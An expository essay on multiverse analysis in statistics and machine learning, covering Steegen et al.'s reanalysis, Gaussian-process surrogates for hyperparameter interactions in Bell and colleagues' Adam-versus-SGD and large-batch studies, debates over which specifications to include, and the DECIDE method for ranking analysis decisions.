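### Multiverse analysis step by step

Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that depend on several settings, such as the outlier coordinates in transformers. A multiverse analysis repeats a study under all reasonable combinations of choices.

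Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* by reexamining a psychology paper. The paper had reported that fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships.

They began by listing the choices involved in turning the survey answers into data. There were five: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next menstrual cycle, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates. They then looked for reasonable alternatives, where possible in other papers by the same researchers, who could hardly call them unreasonable. For the larger of two surveys this gave

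5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270

combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date their cycles. Steegen et al. ran the original analysis on the remaining 210 and reported every p-value.

In the smaller survey, the original paper found a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012). Only 7 of the 120 valid combinations gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as would be expected on average if there were no effect. In the larger survey, 42% to 57% of the combinations were significant for the four outcomes on which the paper had reported an effect.

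The full set of results also showed which choices mattered. Some women answered that they were "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when these women were counted as single, and never significant when they were counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have made this classification choice unnecessary and reduced the 210 combinations to 70. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and it is arguably the most useful thing a researcher can do with the results.

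Bell and Kampman proposed in 2021 that machine learning researchers do the same with hyperparameters. Many hyperparameters are continuous, so nobody can run every combination. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can use a random sample instead of the whole set. They also recommend reporting the combinations whose computation fails, since published papers usually leave them out. For training experiments, that means listing the runs that diverged.

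A multiverse analysis can also strengthen a finding. Linde and colleagues repeated a study of news coverage in 144 ways and found every time that outlets in countries that traded more with China covered China more. Some of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out the possibility that trade had no effect.

### Filling the gaps with a model

Bell and colleagues combine sampling with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the results of runs nobody has done. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For untested settings x, the usual formulas for its prediction and the variance of that prediction are

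μ(x) = kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹Y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

Y holds the measured results, and Σ describes the noise in them. The function k(x, x′) gives the assumed similarity of two settings. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tested setting, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the tested settings. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured results, and the variance grows with distance from the tested settings.

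The procedure starts with configurations spread evenly over the search space. The researcher fits the surrogate, runs the batch of configurations that should most reduce the total uncertainty, and refits.

Bell and colleagues check whether two settings interact by fitting two surrogate models, one in which the settings' effects add up and one in which they can combine freely. They then divide the probability of the data under the additive model by its probability under the other. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, favors additive effects when it is above 1 and an interaction when it is below 1.

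| | Adam and SGD | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Result measured | SGD's test accuracy minus Adam's | test accuracy |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0001 to 0.32 |
| Second setting | Adam's epsilon, 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ | batch size, 16 to 8,192 |
| Networks | VGG-16 | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet18 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |

### Adam against SGD

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that SGD with momentum outperformed Adam and other adaptive optimizers on several tasks. Two later studies repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment and eliminated SGD's advantage by also tuning Adam's epsilon. This refuted the general claim, but a single counterexample can't show how often each optimizer performs better.

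Bell and colleagues mapped the difference between SGD and Adam, training each network for 300 epochs. SGD performed better over a wide band of learning rates starting at about 0.001. Adam performed better below this band and, less certainly, above it. (The paper gives the top of the band as 10 to the power ½, about 3.2, which is outside the range tested, so a minus sign is probably missing.) The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and Adam's epsilon for almost none. A Bayes factor of 2,635 was strong evidence against an interaction between the two.

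The map shows that the conclusion depends on the learning rate, but not which optimizer is better. Both optimizers used the same learning rate at every point, which can skew the comparison because Adam usually works best at much lower rates than SGD. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may matter little for test error once the learning rate is appropriate. Giving each optimizer its own learning rate axis would have tested this directly.

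### Do large batches generalize worse?

Many researchers have reported a large-batch generalization gap, in which test accuracy falls as the batch size grows. Others have reduced it by raising the learning rate along with the batch size. An epoch of 50,000 images takes 500 updates with batches of 100, but only 50 with batches of 1,000. At the same learning rate, the larger batches may therefore move the weights only about a tenth as far per epoch, and multiplying the learning rate by ten roughly compensates.

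Bell and colleagues trained 224 networks to see how learning rate and batch size interact. Nine failed to converge and another 115 did not reach 99% training accuracy, which left 100 for the analysis. Neither setting alone correlated strongly with test accuracy (0.08 for learning rate and −0.2 for batch size). But on both CIFAR datasets and in all three network architectures, the surrogate model showed a plateau on which accuracy held steady as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Accuracy fell when either was too large for the other.

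Bell and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a gap after accounting for the learning rate. They also found no batch size, up to 8,192, beyond which a higher learning rate stopped helping. On this evidence, a gap measured at a fixed learning rate is at least partly an artifact of fixing the rate. The conclusion covers only networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

The statistical evidence for the interaction is weaker than the plateau suggests. The Bayes factor was 0.58, which favors an interaction by only 1.7 to 1. Without the Tiny ImageNet runs, it was 0.34, or about 3 to 1. Neither value is conclusive, although the stated procedure was to keep sampling until the Bayes factor was conclusive.

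Of 42 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, 22 fitted the training images almost perfectly, but none of those 22 classified more than 1% of the test images correctly. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. Bell and colleagues attribute the low test accuracy to overfitting, but overfitted image classifiers usually do much better than chance, so an error in the test labels seems at least as likely.

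Each point on the two maps is also a single run. Neighboring points can partly replace repeated seeds where results change smoothly, but not near a sharp threshold. When Ootani trained on 30% of the table for (ab + c) modulo M, the network grokked on none of ten seeds with M = 5 and on all ten with M = 6, probably because 5 divides the ten possible digits evenly, which gives the inputs extra structure. A smooth surrogate fitted to the other values of M could easily have missed the failure at M = 5.

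### When bad combinations swamp good ones

The choice of dataset accounted for 83% of the variation in the large-batch study, probably because of the failures on Tiny ImageNet. One faulty option can therefore account for most of the variation in a multiverse analysis. Political scientists have been arguing about a similar problem.

In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas reran analyses of four topics under a huge number of specifications. The estimates were highly sensitive, mainly to the choice of sample and outcome measure. Katrin Auspurg objected in a letter that including unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a few thoughtful models test robustness better than "billions of regressions". In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*,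 Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) explain that after Auspurg settled on one precise research question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set of models may assume away the uncertainty under study. They add that more than 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set are statistically insignificant. Their point about disagreement is good, but the count of insignificant estimates is weaker evidence, because an imprecise estimate need not contradict a precise one.

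The same problem arises when researchers summarize training runs in one number. Ootani's network grokked in 34% of runs when averaged over the four weight decay settings, but that figure doesn't describe any of the settings, and adding more extreme values of weight decay would lower it further. Rohrer and colleagues relay a warning about the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent results in a multiverse are the most likely to be true. Reporting the rate at each setting avoids these problems. It also helps to define the question narrowly enough to exclude settings at which the network can't learn at all.

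Which choices a multiverse analysis should include also depends on its purpose. An analysis meant to criticize a published result can reasonably include any choice the original researchers might have made, even a poor one. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom helped introduce the method in 2016, consider such criticism its natural use and "urge against taking it too seriously" as a way to settle substantive questions.

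### The range is also a choice

A researcher can still influence the result by choosing which settings to vary and how far. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that each ran a multiverse-style analysis of the same surveys of teenagers. One team concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being is small. The other changed some analysis decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

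The Adam comparison may have a similar weakness. Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum when its epsilon is far larger than the typical gradient, and a sweep that stops at an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ may not reach that point. Epsilon could then appear to hardly matter only because the range was too narrow.

Bell and colleagues reply that choosing bounds is more principled than choosing single points, and that stating the search space makes the researcher's assumptions visible and lets others extend the space. This seems right. A reader can see that epsilon stopped at 10⁻⁴, but would have no hint that the setting might matter if the paper had used only the default. Linde and colleagues also recommend that researchers preregister the combinations they select.

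### Cost and model size

Running many combinations is expensive. Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of GPU time, costing about $775, for networks that are tiny by current standards. They argue that researchers already spend much of this compute on trial and error, and that compute spent on results that don't hold up is wasted anyway. A surrogate reduces the number of runs, but hundreds of full pretraining runs are still unaffordable. For costly methods, Linde and colleagues recommend a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations.

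A representative run of Ootani's network, by contrast, took 67 seconds on a CPU, so 300 such runs would take less than six hours. The more serious limitation for toy experiments is that model size is itself one of the choices. A multiverse of small networks can show that a result survives every other reasonable change, but not that it holds at a thousand times the size.

### Ranking the decisions

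A common way to find which choices most affect the results is to fit a regression and compare its coefficients. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can rank the choices wrongly.

In one constructed example, a model has three on-off settings. Accuracy changes by 5 points depending on whether the first two settings match, and by 4 points depending on the third. Switching the first setting therefore raises accuracy by 5 points in half the cases and lowers it by 5 points in the other half. A regression without interaction terms averages these effects to zero and ranks the third setting highest.

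Their method, DECIDE, instead compares only runs that differ in a single decision. In its standard form, it calculates

importance of a decision = average, over all combinations of the other choices, of the variance across its options

This gives 0.025² = 0.000625 for each of the first two settings and 0.02² = 0.0004 for the third, which ranks them correctly. The choice of average and variance also affects the ranking. In another constructed example, one of twelve settings does almost nothing unless six others are all switched on, in which case it lowers accuracy by 30 points. That setting ranks last by average variance but first by the largest change it can cause.

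DECIDE needs the result of every combination, so it suits small grids better than continuous ranges. Bell and colleagues calculated closely related importance scores from their surrogate's predictions instead of actual runs. Their surrogate allows for interactions, so it avoids the regression's specific error, but the scores are only as accurate as its predictions. A simple safeguard would be to hold back some runs and check whether the surrogate predicts their results.

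This kind of checking is more pressing when AI agents analyze data. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that agents introduce methodological choices that analysts accept without examining them closely. Human analysts already often get different results from the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 published claims, and only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result.

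Agents could also help. Other researchers have begun using them to work through multiverses in meta-analyses, and Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that agents could score their own decisions and flag the fragile ones. Several agents given the same brief might also propose reasonable setups that a single researcher would overlook. But if they all ran on the same model and shared its biases, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.
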